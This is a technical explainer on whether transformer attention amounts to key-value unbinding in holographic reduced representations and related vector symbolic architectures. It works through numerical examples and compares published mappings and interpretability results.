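# Transformer attention as key-value unbinding in holographic reduced representations

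## Vector binding and transformer attention: the operations compared

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models, and attention is the operation it uses to move information from one position in a text to another. A vector symbolic architecture (VSA), also called hyperdimensional computing, dates from around 1990. It represents symbols as long vectors and combines them into structures with a few algebraic operations. Both attention and VSAs store associations between pairs of vectors and return one member of a pair when given the other. A VSA binds a pair with a special kind of multiplication and later unbinds it by dividing one member back out. An attention head, the basic unit of attention, compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns mostly the value vectors that belong to the best-matching keys. Is this retrieval the same operation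 as unbinding?

Whether transformer attention is a form of unbinding depends partly on the vector symbolic architecture (VSA), since different VSAs use different kinds of multiplication to bind vectors, and partly on what the transformer stores.

### Binding, superposition, permutation and clean-up

Adding property vectors together records which properties are present in a scene, but not which ones belong to the same object. Suppose a single vector represents a red circle and a blue triangle as the sum of four vectors, one for each property. As Plate (1995) points out in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, the standard account of the VSA of that name, a red triangle and a blue circle would have the same sum.

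Vector addition, which researchers in vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) call superposition or bundling, is useful because the sum of a few long random vectors resembles each of them and very little else. Two vectors resemble each other when their dot product is large. The dot product is calculated by multiplying matching components and adding the results, and it is zero for perpendicular vectors.

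Binding supplies the grouping. It joins two vectors into one that resembles neither, and unbinding recovers either member, given the other. In the usual vocabulary one member is a role, meaning a slot such as "colour", and the other a filler, meaning the content of the slot, such as "red". Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, use the example of a red cat and a blue dog. With ∘ for binding, the stored vector is

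$$s = \text{red} \circ \text{cat} + \text{blue} \circ \text{dog}$$

To find out which animal was red, one unbinds with "red", which means binding $s$ with the inverse of "red":

$$\text{red}^{-1} \circ s = \text{cat} + \text{red}^{-1} \circ \text{blue} \circ \text{dog}$$

The last term is cross-talk, the noise that the other stored pairs add to a retrieved vector. It does not resemble "cat", "dog" or any other word in the vocabulary, so clean-up can remove it by comparing the noisy vector with a list of all known vectors and outputting the most similar one. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) cautions that cross-talk counts as noise only because it is absent from this list. If the list contained that term as an item, clean-up could not separate it from the valid items.

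Permutation, the remaining operation, reorders the components of a vector by a fixed rule. The result looks unrelated to the original, and reversing the reordering restores the original exactly. VSA researchers use permutation mostly to mark order, for instance by applying it three times to the vector for the third word in a sequence. It can also act as a kind of binding, with the reordering rule in place of the role vector.

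Nearly perpendicular vectors are enough for all of this. A space of $D$ dimensions has only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $D$, as Kleyko and colleagues explain. Random vectors therefore work, and the vocabulary can be far larger than $D$.

### Circular convolution and its two inverses

What remains is to choose the multiplication. Holographic reduced representations (HRR) use circular convolution. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with $n$ components, numbered from 0,

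$$(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a_k \, b_{(j-k) \bmod n}$$

The result also has $n$ components, which appealed to Plate. Because a bound pair is the same sort of object as its members, it can be bound again. For example, the vector for "Mark ate the fish" can fill a role inside the vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", and both have the same number of components as the vector for "fish".

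The formula is opaque, but the Fourier transform makes it simple. The transform rewrites a vector as a list of complex numbers, one per frequency, each with a magnitude and an angle. Convolution then becomes component-by-component multiplication (written ⊙):

$$\mathcal{F}(a \circledast b) = \mathcal{F}(a) \odot \mathcal{F}(b)$$

Multiplying complex numbers multiplies their magnitudes and adds their angles. Undoing a binding with $a$ therefore requires dividing by the magnitudes of $a$'s Fourier components and subtracting their angles. If the $j$-th Fourier component of $a$ is $r_j e^{i\theta_j}$, the corresponding component of its exact inverse is $r_j^{-1} e^{-i\theta_j}$.

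Plate usually unbinds with an approximate inverse, the involution $a^*$, instead of the exact one. The involution keeps the first component and reverses the order of the rest, so $(c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3)$ becomes $(c_0, c_3, c_2, c_1)$. Older papers call this unbinding procedure circular correlation. The Fourier components of $a^*$ are $r_j e^{-i\theta_j}$, so they have the same angles as those of the exact inverse, but their magnitudes are $r_j$ instead of $1/r_j$.

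The approximate inverse is preferred to the exact one because the exact inverse can amplify noise. A random vector nearly always has some frequencies at which $r_j$ is small, and there the exact inverse multiplies everything by a large number. This does no harm when memory holds one clean pair. With several pairs, the exact inverse also magnifies their cross-talk at those frequencies, and the signal ends up further below the noise than with the approximate inverse, which leaves the magnitudes alone.

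Plate gives a sufficient condition for the involution to work: the components of every vector are independent random numbers from the same distribution, with mean zero and variance $1/n$, which makes the expected length of a vector about one. For normally distributed components, unbinding a single pair then gives

$$a^* \circledast (a \circledast x) \approx (1 + \xi)\,x + \eta$$

where the random number $\xi$ has variance $2/n$ and each component of the noise vector $\eta$ has variance $(n-1)/n^2$. For $n$ in the hundreds or thousands, Plate's typical range, $\xi$ is negligible. The noise vector is not. It has $n$ components of variance about $1/n$ each, which makes it about as long as $x$ itself, and this is with only one pair in memory! Retrieval works anyway because $\eta$ points nowhere in particular. Its dot product with any given vector in the vocabulary is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while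 the dot product of $x$ with itself is about one. An HRR memory holds enough to recognise an item and too little to reproduce it, which is why clean-up is a working part of the scheme.

The two inverses coincide for a vector with $r_j = 1$ at every frequency, which Plate calls unitary. Frady, Kleyko and colleagues (2021), in *Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations*, advise against drawing base vectors from a normal distribution, as Plate originally did, because such vectors are hardly ever exactly unitary. One can instead draw the angles at random and set every magnitude to one. Ganesan and colleagues, who wanted to train neural networks through HRR operations and found Plate's original method too unstable, start from a normal draw and divide each Fourier component by its magnitude.

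A simulation that Plate ran with 512-component vectors illustrates the input that clean-up receives. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" was the sum of a label for eating, the eater role bound to Mark, and the eaten role bound to the fish. Unbinding the eater role produced a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored so high because Plate had built all three people partly from the same feature vectors, including "person". When Plate queried "John ate" for an object, which the sentence lacks, no match was above 0.07.

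Extracting a role from a nested sentence is harder. Extracting the eater directly from "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" gave Mark a score only slightly higher than Paul's (0.27 to 0.23). It is safer to extract the inner sentence first and clean it up, which restores the original vector for "Mark ate the fish", and then extract the eater from that vector.

### Phasors, fractional powers and tensor products

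Convolution is elementwise multiplication in the Fourier domain, so Fourier holographic reduced representations (FHRR), also due to Plate, work there directly. Their vectors consist of phasors, which are complex numbers of magnitude one, so each component is defined by its angle. Binding adds these angles, and unbinding subtracts them by multiplying by the complex conjugate. Every symbol vector is unitary by construction, so unbinding a single pair is exact and the only noise is cross-talk from other pairs. The similarity of two vectors is the average cosine of their angle differences.

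Phasors also make it possible to represent numbers. In fractional power encoding one picks a random phasor vector $z$ and represents the number $x$ by $z^x$, multiplying every angle by $x$. Binding two encoded numbers then encodes their sum:

$$z^x \odot z^y = z^{x+y}$$

Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2022), in *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations*, apply this to logarithms, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers. The vector for log 603,329 is the vector for log 757 bound to the vector for log 797, so factorising the integer means recovering the two vectors that were bound.

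The similarity of $z^x$ and $z^y$ depends only on the difference $d = x - y$. Frady and colleagues show that when the angles are drawn uniformly from the whole circle, the similarity follows the sinc function, $\sin(\pi d)/(\pi d)$. This function is one at zero and exactly zero at every other whole number, with small oscillations that shrink as the difference grows. The vectors for neighbouring integers are therefore as dissimilar as those for unrelated symbols, while the vectors for 2 and 2.1 are very similar. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of marking word order in transformers, also rotate coordinates through angles proportional to a number.

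Tensor product representations, which Smolensky published in 1990, predate HRR and bind more lavishly. The outer product of a filler $v$ and a role $k$ is a matrix $v k^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i k_j$. A memory of several pairs is a sum of such matrices, and unbinding multiplies that sum by a role:

$$M = \sum_m v_m k_m^\top, \qquad M k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\, v_1 + (k_2 \cdot k_1)\, v_2 + \dots$$

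If the roles are perpendicular and have length one, every term except the first is zero, and unbinding returns $v_1$ exactly. If the roles are only linearly independent (no role is a weighted sum of the others), retrieval is still exact as long as unbinding uses a specially computed set of vectors instead of the roles.

Outer-product binding has the drawback that its result grows with each added vector. Binding two vectors of $D$ components takes $D^2$ numbers, and binding three takes $D^3$. Kleyko and colleagues leave open whether the scheme is a VSA, since that depends on whether a VSA must have a fixed number of dimensions. The scheme is closely related to HRR, because summing the $D \times D$ outer product of two vectors along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, gives their circular convolution.

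### A worked example

Four components are far too few for Plate's statistics, but they are enough for the arithmetic if the keys are unitary. Take the keys (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The Fourier components of the first are 1, −i, −1 and i, all of magnitude one, and those of the second have magnitude one as well. Convolving a vector with the first key moves every component one place to the right, with the last wrapping round to the front. The second key moves everything two places. (It is also the first key bound to itself, so the two keys encode the numbers 1 and 2 as powers of a single base vector.)

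Let the first key store the value (1, 2, 0, −1) and the second the value (2, −1, 1, 0). The bound pairs are

- first pair, shifted by one: (−1, 1, 2, 0)
- second pair, shifted by two: (1, 0, 2, −1)

and their sum, the entire memory, is (0, 1, 4, −1).

Unbinding with the first key shifts the sum back by one place, which gives (1, 4, −1, 0). This differs from the first value, (1, 2, 0, −1), by (0, 2, −1, 1), which is the second value shifted two places forward when stored and one place back by the unbinding. Clean-up takes the dot product of (1, 4, −1, 0) with each known value and gets 9 for the first and −3 for the second. Both values have the same length, so their scores can be compared directly, and clean-up picks the first. Unbinding with the second key gives (4, −1, 0, 1), which scores 1 with the first value and 9 with the second, so clean-up picks the second.

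The tensor product handles the same pairs without noise. Its memory is a 4 × 4 matrix with the first value in the second column, the second value in the third column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the first key returns the second column, which is exactly the first value. Summing the matrix along its wrapped diagonals gives back (0, 1, 4, −1). Because the keys in this example are perpendicular, all the cross-talk in the HRR version comes from compressing sixteen numbers into four.

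### One attention head

In a transformer, each position $i$ in the text has a running vector $x_i$, the residual stream. An attention head has three learned matrices that turn this vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key for what other positions match against, and the value for what they get if the match is good. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key, and passes the scores through the softmax function:

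$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The exponential makes all the weights positive and the division makes them add up to one, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, the sums run only over position $i$ and earlier positions.

A layer has several heads side by side. An output matrix $W_O$ maps each head's result back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds all of them in:

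$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

A feed-forward network then adds its own output, which it computes separately at each position. The next layer starts from the result and does the same. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote there only by adding the negative of it.

A model that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time would waste effort by recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. It keeps them instead, in the key-value cache. After token $t$, the cache for one head is

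$$C_t = C_{t-1} \cup \{(k_t, v_t)\}$$

so each token adds one more pair to the list.

If such a cache holds the keys and values of the worked example and the query equals the first key, the dot products are 1 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.5 and 0, and softmax then gives weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. The output is roughly (1.38, 0.87, 0.38, −0.62), a rather poor retrieval. Multiplying the query by 10 gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007 and an output of (1.01, 1.98, 0.01, −0.99), which is nearly the value stored with the first key.

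These numbers show two differences from HRR. In HRR, the error was the second value scrambled by a shift, and a clean-up step had to separate it from the signal. In attention, the error is the unscrambled second value with a small weight, and a longer query vector shrinks it without any list of known vectors.

The other difference lies in the memory. No step in the head's computation multiplies a key by a value. The cache holds the two side by side, and the only thing a key does is set the weight on its own value. The HRR memory was four numbers in which both pairs had merged, and it would still be four numbers after a third pair, only noisier. (How many pairs each kind of memory can usefully hold is a separate matter.)

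The residual stream looks more like a VSA memory than the cache does, because it has a fixed width and is updated only by addition. But each head adds a mixture of values projected through $W_O$, and showing that such mixtures are bound pairs requires a further argument.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In a VSA, it is the operation of adding vectors, usually bound pairs, to store them together. In interpretability research, which studies the internals of neural networks, it is the claim that trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

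Both senses of "superposition" rely on the many nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space, but neither implies the other. A network could add ten exactly perpendicular vectors in a thousand-dimensional space, which would be superposition in the VSA sense without any crowding. It could also pack ten thousand features into those thousand dimensions without binding a role to a filler. Evidence that networks crowd their features is therefore not by itself evidence that they do VSA algebra. Below, "superposition" means vector addition unless otherwise specified.

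### Positions on the analogy

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) takes the analogy furthest as a description of ordinary transformers. It interprets attention as approximate, or "soft", unbinding, with queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, the softmax weights performing the retrieval, and the residual stream superposing the results. Dhayalkar grants that the fit is loose, and expects it to be best when keys are nearly orthogonal and each query puts most of its weight on a few positions.

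On a stricter view, the identity holds only for linear attention, the variant without the softmax. Without the exponential and the division in the formula above, the output is $\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$. This is the query multiplied by a sum of key-value outer products, the same matrix $M$ as in Smolensky's scheme, so the head performs exactly tensor-product unbinding. With the softmax, the identity fails because the exponential of a dot product does not factor into a form that can be stored in $M$ before the query is known.

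Other researchers use the analogy to build transformers that replace softmax attention with holographic binding, then measure how well these models learn. Success would show that binding can serve the same function as attention, but not that standard attention already performs binding.

One can also argue that the resemblance is superficial, because any memory that looks things up by content has keys, values and some measure of similarity between a key and a query. On this view, attention is a soft lookup table, and calling its keys "roles" adds vocabulary but not the algebra, because a head has no bound vector to unbind and nothing it computes could serve as a filler inside a larger structure the way "Mark ate the fish" could for Plate.

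## Attention read as soft unbinding of roles and fillers

Attention is a soft lookup table, but that description leaves open what the keys and values represent. Dhayalkar starts from this question. Language models do well on many reasoning tasks but then fail on the same task with renamed variables, and he thinks explaining these failures requires an account of roles and fillers.

On his reading, the key matrix $W_K$ extracts the role that a token plays in the text, such as subject, object, premise or conclusion. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the filler, and the query matrix $W_Q$ determines which role to look up for the current position. The unbinding is "soft" because the softmax gives every filler some weight, with the most going to those whose roles best match the query. Each head has its own three matrices, so a layer with twelve heads runs twelve role-filler schemes in parallel.

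### When the match is close

The analogy works best when the keys are orthogonal and a query puts all its weight on one position. The head then outputs exactly the value at that position. A tensor product memory with orthogonal roles would return the same vector, as would an HRR memory after a successful clean-up.

Real attention heads do not unbind exactly, but Dhayalkar names three conditions under which they come close: the keys are nearly perpendicular to each other, attention is sparse (most of the weight falls on a few positions), and normalisation keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent.

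Perpendicular keys do not automatically make attention sparse. A key perpendicular to the query has a score of 0, which the exponential in the softmax turns into 1. If the matching key scores 3, it gets 95% of the weight against one perpendicular key but only 2% against 999 of them. Its score would have to rise to about 9.9 to get 95% again. In tensor-product unbinding, by contrast, perpendicular roles contribute nothing, however many there are.

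A dot product depends on length as well as direction, so without normalisation an unusually long vector could produce a high-scoring key largely regardless of its role. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before a head reads it, a step called layer normalisation.

Dhayalkar expects trained models to meet these conditions only in part, because their keys overlap, many heads serve several functions at once, and some heads spread their attention widely. He considers designs such as Longformer and BigBird closer to a VSA because each token attends to only some of the others, so fewer stored pairs can interfere.

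### A different mapping for GPT-2

A year earlier, in December 2024, researchers who compared VSAs with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had handed out the labels differently. In their mapping the query and key matrices do the unbinding, the values belong to the bundling, and the output matrix $W_O$ binds the bundle before the layer adds it back to the residual stream. (They also looked for signs of these operations in GPT-2 itself.)

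| Part of an attention head | Dhayalkar | GPT-2 mapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query and key matrices | produce the role cue and the stored roles | unbind |
| Value matrix | produces the fillers | bundles, together with the weighted sum |
| Softmax weights | bind and unbind | set each item's share of the bundle |
| Weighted sum of values | returns the retrieved filler | bundles |
| Output matrix | carries the result back to the residual stream | binds |

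The two mappings differ in which operation they treat as binding and in what they treat as a role. In Dhayalkar's mapping, a role is a key vector, which the model computes anew from each text, whereas in the GPT-2 mapping the role belongs to a matrix that stays fixed after training.

### One prompt under both mappings

An idealised transformer with two layers of one head each can correctly continue the prompt "cup red hat blue cup" with "red". This assumes that every word is one token, the word vectors are perpendicular, and the feed-forward networks do nothing.

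The head in the first layer attends to the preceding word and copies it. Its value and output matrices multiply into a single matrix, $M_{\text{prev}} = W_V W_O$, which moves the copied word into directions of its own. After this layer the residual stream at the two colour words is

$$x_{\text{red}} = \text{red} + \text{cup}\,M_{\text{prev}}, \qquad x_{\text{blue}} = \text{blue} + \text{hat}\,M_{\text{prev}}$$

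In the second layer, the key matrix extracts only the copied word and the value matrix extracts only the original one. The position of "red" therefore has the key "cup" and the value "red". The query at the end of the prompt is "cup". If the matching key scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, "red" gets 97% of the weight, and the output matrix maps the value "red" into the directions that determine the next word.

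Under Dhayalkar's mapping, the second head unbinds a pair in which "cup" is the role and "red" is the filler. Under the GPT-2 mapping, both words are fillers. The first head's output matrix binds "cup" to the role "previous word", the second head's key matrix undoes that binding, and the second head's output matrix binds "red" to the role "next word".

The accounts are compatible in this example. The first head pairs "cup" with "red" by writing "cup" at the position of "red", so that a single vector contains both. This write is the binding step in the GPT-2 mapping, and it also supplies the key required in Dhayalkar's mapping.

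### What binds a key to its value?

The second head never multiplies "cup" by "red", so Dhayalkar's mapping needs another operation to do the binding. He describes the attention weights as soft binding coefficients, which measure how strongly the query's role matches each stored role. But these weights do not exist until there is a query, whereas a VSA's memory holds bound pairs before any query.

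He also holds that each attention output corresponds to one or more bound pairs, which the residual stream then superposes. The example contradicts this. If the two objects are swapped, so that the prompt reads "hat red cup blue hat", the second head's output is still 97% "red", with a slightly different remainder. The output contains the colour and almost no trace of the object it belonged to. Unbinding should return the filler without its role, so this result is correct, but adding such outputs together stores fillers rather than pairs. To store pairs, the model would have to bind the retrieved filler again, and the GPT-2 mapping has a step for this.

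There is a way to make the unbinding exact. Give each position $j$ a role vector $e_j$ with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $\alpha$ be the list of softmax weights. Then

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j e_j^\top\Big)\alpha$$

Attention is tensor-product unbinding if the roles are positions and the cue is a blend of positions. The keys are then no longer part of the memory and serve only to compute the cue. But any list is a tensor product representation in this sense, with one role per entry, so the claim that attention is unbinding becomes true but nearly empty.

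Soft unbinding does describe what some models appear to do. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) finds that models trained only on text match colours with shapes through implicit binding. One token finds the position of the colour, another independently finds the position of its shape, and the answer token retrieves the right item by matching position indices. The two streams never exchange information about colour or shape. Models that had trained on images passed along the colour or shape itself. This is closer to a role cue in Dhayalkar's sense, although a model can pass a colour along without multiplying it by anything.

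Part of the trouble is that "binding" names both a problem, keeping track of what belongs with what, and an operation. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), for example, credits the attention layer, which is ordinary softmax attention with a penalty for distance, with solving the binding problem of associating numbers with the operators that govern them. Attention clearly can solve the problem, as the cup and hat example shows. It is disputed whether it does so by the VSA operation, and Dhayalkar's own design proposals suggest a gap between standard attention and that operation. He proposes adding heads that multiply role vectors by fillers, component by component, in place of the usual value projection.

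### Binding by a fixed matrix

The GPT-2 mapping has an operation to point to, but it is a matrix acting on one vector, whereas HRR binding combines two. Some VSAs allow this. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, proposed one called MBAT (matrix binding of additive terms), in which each role is a fixed random matrix. Leaving out some bookkeeping terms, "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" becomes

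$$V = M_{\text{actor}}(\text{the} + \text{smart} + \text{girl}) + M_{\text{verb}}\,\text{saw} + M_{\text{object}}(\text{the} + \text{gray} + \text{elephant})$$

The matrices are written to the left of the vectors here, which is only a difference in notation. To check whether the girl is the actor, we multiply "girl" by $M_{\text{actor}}$ and take the dot product with $V$. The dot product is large if she is the actor and close to zero if she is the object, because $M_{\text{actor}}\,\text{girl}$ and $M_{\text{object}}\,\text{girl}$ are nearly orthogonal.

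Binding by permutation is a special case of binding by matrix multiplication, since a matrix can reorder a vector's components. HRR binding with a fixed role is another, because convolving with a fixed vector is linear and so can be written as multiplication by a matrix.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, had already noticed the resemblance to transformers, saying that attention layers do something "not unlike matrix binding". They describe a sum such as $x + A_1 y_1 + A_2 y_2$ as writing to slots, where each matrix defines a slot from which later layers can read. But they think product-based VSAs such as HRR do not obviously map onto deep learning architectures.

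They list three ways in which the analogy with matrix binding is inexact. First, transformers contain nonlinear steps, such as layer normalisation. Second, each head's output matrix has low rank, so it can write to only a small part of the residual stream. Third, nothing guarantees that the output matrices of different heads are nearly orthogonal or far from the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. A head whose combined matrix is close to the identity would write "cup" in the same directions as an ordinary "cup", and a later layer could not determine which of the two words came first.

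Low rank is the least worrying of these. A head does not need to carry every feature of a word, and Wattenberg and Viégas point out that retrieval still works for the features whose length the matrix roughly preserves. Matrices with very different scales would do more harm. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) describes how, with random matrices, the entries of $M_{\text{actor}}$ can be so much larger than those of $M_{\text{object}}$ that the object effectively vanishes from the sum. Nested structures make the imbalance worse because they multiply several matrices together. Random orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve length, but ordinary training does not constrain $W_O$ to be orthogonal.

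The labels for individual matrices are also partly a matter of convention. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ by $W_V R$ and $W_O$ by $R^{-1} W_O$ leaves the head's function unchanged, because the two matrices affect its output only through their product $W_V W_O$. One can say that this product moves a word from one role to another, as $M_{\text{prev}}$ does, but the computation does not determine how much of that move is due to $W_V$ and how much to $W_O$, so nothing in it identifies $W_O$ as the matrix that binds.

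A more serious limit is that a model has only as many of these roles as it has learned matrices. $M_{\text{prev}}$ can mark any word as the previous word, but no matrix makes "cup" a role for "red" in a text that pairs them for the first time. In HRR, any vector can serve as a role, even a newly drawn random one. The transformer in the example gets this flexibility from matching queries with keys. The GPT-2 mapping explains the writing, while Dhayalkar's explains the lookup better.

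### Reasoning failures and three proposed measures

Dhayalkar uses his mapping to sort reasoning errors by cause. Variable confusion, in which a model duplicates or swaps variables, suggests that roles are poorly separated from fillers or that later bindings have overwritten earlier ones. If a model swaps the roles of premise and conclusion, he suspects a problem with how it encodes position. Inconsistent answers to related questions may arise when superposed bindings from different contexts interfere.

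In the cup example, such an error could arise if "hat" were changed to "mug" and the two keys were so alike that the query "cup" scored 5 with one and 4.5 with the other. Ignoring the remaining positions, the weights would be 62% for "red" and 38% for "blue", and the model would be close to confusing the two colours.

This mechanism is plausible, but a plain soft lookup table with similar keys would produce the same error. Dhayalkar's paper is a conceptual synthesis with no experiments, so it includes no actual error traced to overlapping roles.

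It does propose three measures of "VSA-likeness". To measure role-filler recoverability, a researcher would introduce known roles and fillers, through the prompt or by editing the residual stream, and test how well a probe recovers a filler given its role. To measure interference under superposition, the researcher would repeat the test with several pairs at once, varying their number and similarity, to get a curve comparable to those for VSA memories. To measure alignment with VSA operators, the researcher would test how closely known operations, such as convolution or a fixed permutation, can be fitted to what a head does.

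Recoverability is necessary for the analogy but proves little by itself, because a list of separately stored pairs would also score highly. Interference could be better evidence, because a softmax head can counter it with a higher matching score and an HRR memory cannot. The model has to form the pairs itself, though, because a test that inserts vectors bound by convolution into the residual stream will mostly show how the model processes vectors it did not produce.

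Once the attention weights are fixed, a head applies the same matrix, $W_V W_O$, to every position it reads. The alignment measure fits a permutation or a convolution with a fixed role to that matrix, so it tests whether the head binds by a fixed matrix. A good fit would support the GPT-2 mapping but would not show whether keys are bound to values.

Dhayalkar also proposes correlating VSA-likeness scores with performance. He reads step-by-step reasoning in language models as repeated updates to an internal state, each adding role-filler pairs, much as a program assigns values to variables. If that is right, models with higher scores should give more consistent answers and handle renamed variables better. The lookup-table view does not imply this prediction, which could be false.

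### Role-filler structure in hidden states

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a rival account that uses roles and fillers without the claim about attention, proposing that a network's hidden states are tensor product representations, whichever operations produced them. They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. They summed the outer products of each sentence's word and role vectors, passed the sum through a linear map, and trained the vectors and the map to reproduce the model's activations.

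The reconstruction captured over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), measured at the full stop. For models that specialise in turning whole sentences into vectors, it captured over 90%. Zhang and McCoy also used the reconstruction to edit activations, replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role. Across layers and token positions, these edits changed OLMo2's answers in almost the same way as copying activations from a sentence about a linguist, with a correlation of 0.9998.

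These results are good evidence that the parts of a simple sentence contribute separately and additively to a hidden state, but weaker evidence for tensor products in particular. For a fixed role, taking the outer product and applying a linear map is equivalent to multiplying the word vector by a matrix, as in MBAT. In the editing experiment, the word vectors had 128 components for a vocabulary of only 82 words, so the reconstruction could have used an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as "actor" as subject and "actor" as object. Zhang and McCoy partly answer this with an exploratory test in which the reconstruction also worked for combinations they had left out of its training.

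*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Dhayalkar's recoverability measure. They asked whether a probe can tell if an entity such as "the doctor" is the agent or the patient of a verb, in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They varied the entity's position and the grammatical construction independently of its role, so that probes could not infer the role from word order. They also tested each probe on pairs of entities that it had not seen in training. Linear probes on the full residual stream were right almost every time.

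The same probes failed on the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream whose directions promote particular output words. They did worse there than on a random subspace of the same rank. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed which entity the model named as the agent, but it changed the underlying role assignment no more than control pushes of equal strength did.

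The residual stream therefore contains role information in a form that carries over to new entities. However, Dawlah and colleagues recovered the role of a given entity, while Dhayalkar's measure is for recovering the filler of a given role. Their result also does not depend on multiplicative binding, since a model that added an "agent" vector to the residual stream at the position of "doctor" would pass the same test.

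## Attention without softmax as exact tensor-product unbinding

Softmax attention never multiplies a key by a value, so Dhayalkar's mapping lacks an operation that binds the two. If one removes the softmax, the missing multiplication turns up after a little rearranging. Take a head's output at one position, drop the exponential and the division, and ignore the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. If the query $q$, the keys $k_j$ and the values $v_j$ are columns, then

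$$\begin{aligned} o &= \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j \\ &= \sum_j v_j\, (k_j^\top q) \\ &= \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q = M q \end{aligned}$$

The first line is attention with raw dot products as weights, and the last is unbinding in Smolensky's scheme, with the keys as roles. They differ only in the order of multiplication, so they agree for every choice of keys, values and queries. Dhayalkar's conditions, such as nearly perpendicular keys, affect how clean the retrieval is but aren't needed for the identity.

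Two pairs in two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the key (1, 0) store the value (2, 1) and the key (0, 1) store the value (−1, 3). The memory is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by (1, 0) returns its first column, (2, 1). Attention gets the same answer from the scores, which are 1 and 0.

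Now change the second key to (0.6, 0.8). It still has length one, but its dot product with the first key is 0.6. The memory becomes

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.8 \\ 2.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the query (1, 0) returns (1.4, 2.8), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second. A clean-up step that compared raw dot products would now pick the wrong value, by 7.0 to 5.6. A longer query does not help either. In softmax attention it sharpens the choice between keys, but here it lengthens the wanted value and the cross-talk by the same factor.

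The query (1, −0.75) recovers the first value exactly. It is perpendicular to the second key and has a dot product of 1 with the first, so $M$ returns (2, 1). Smolensky's scheme allows specially computed unbinding vectors like this one when the roles are linearly independent. An attention head has separate query and key matrices, so it could in principle produce such a query. But the right query depends on all the other keys in memory, and $W_Q$ acts only on the residual stream at the current position.

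### An HRR memory as a compressed matrix

Circular convolution uses the same products as the outer product and then adds some of them together. For vectors of $n$ components,

$$(v \circledast k)_m = \sum_{i + j \,\equiv\, m \;(\mathrm{mod}\; n)} v_i k_j$$

Component $m$ collects the matrix entries $v_i k_j$ whose row and column numbers add up to $m$, or to $m + n$ where the diagonal wraps around. Call this summing operation $C$. It is linear, so one can apply it to the whole memory or to each pair separately:

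$$C(M) = \sum_j C(v_j k_j^\top) = \sum_j v_j \circledast k_j$$

The right-hand side is an HRR memory, so an HRR store is the linear-attention store for the same keys and values, compressed from $n^2$ numbers to $n$. For keys and values of 128 components, it holds 128 numbers instead of 16,384. The matrix doesn't have to be built first, because the fast Fourier transform computes the convolution directly in a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$, as *Multi-label Learning with Random Circular Vectors* (2024) notes. Kleyko and colleagues mention a more general family, "quadratic binding", which includes both the outer product and circular convolution.

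With the perpendicular keys of the example, the main diagonal of $M$ holds 2 and 3 and the other diagonal holds −1 and 1, so the HRR memory is (5, 0). This vector doesn't determine $M$, because a matrix with 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere would compress to the same two numbers.

The most obvious loss in HRR is exact retrieval. Perpendicular keys keep the pairs apart in the matrix but not in HRR, as in the earlier four-component example, because HRR unbinding scrambles the other values rather than removing them. If the keys are unitary, each scrambled value keeps its full length however different the keys are.

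The compression also discards the information about which vector was the key. Swapping the key and value transposes their outer product, and a matrix and its transpose have the same wrapped diagonal sums. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that this is a particular problem for nested structures, where order matters. The survey describes a remedy, shuffled circular convolution, in which swapping the two vectors changes the result.

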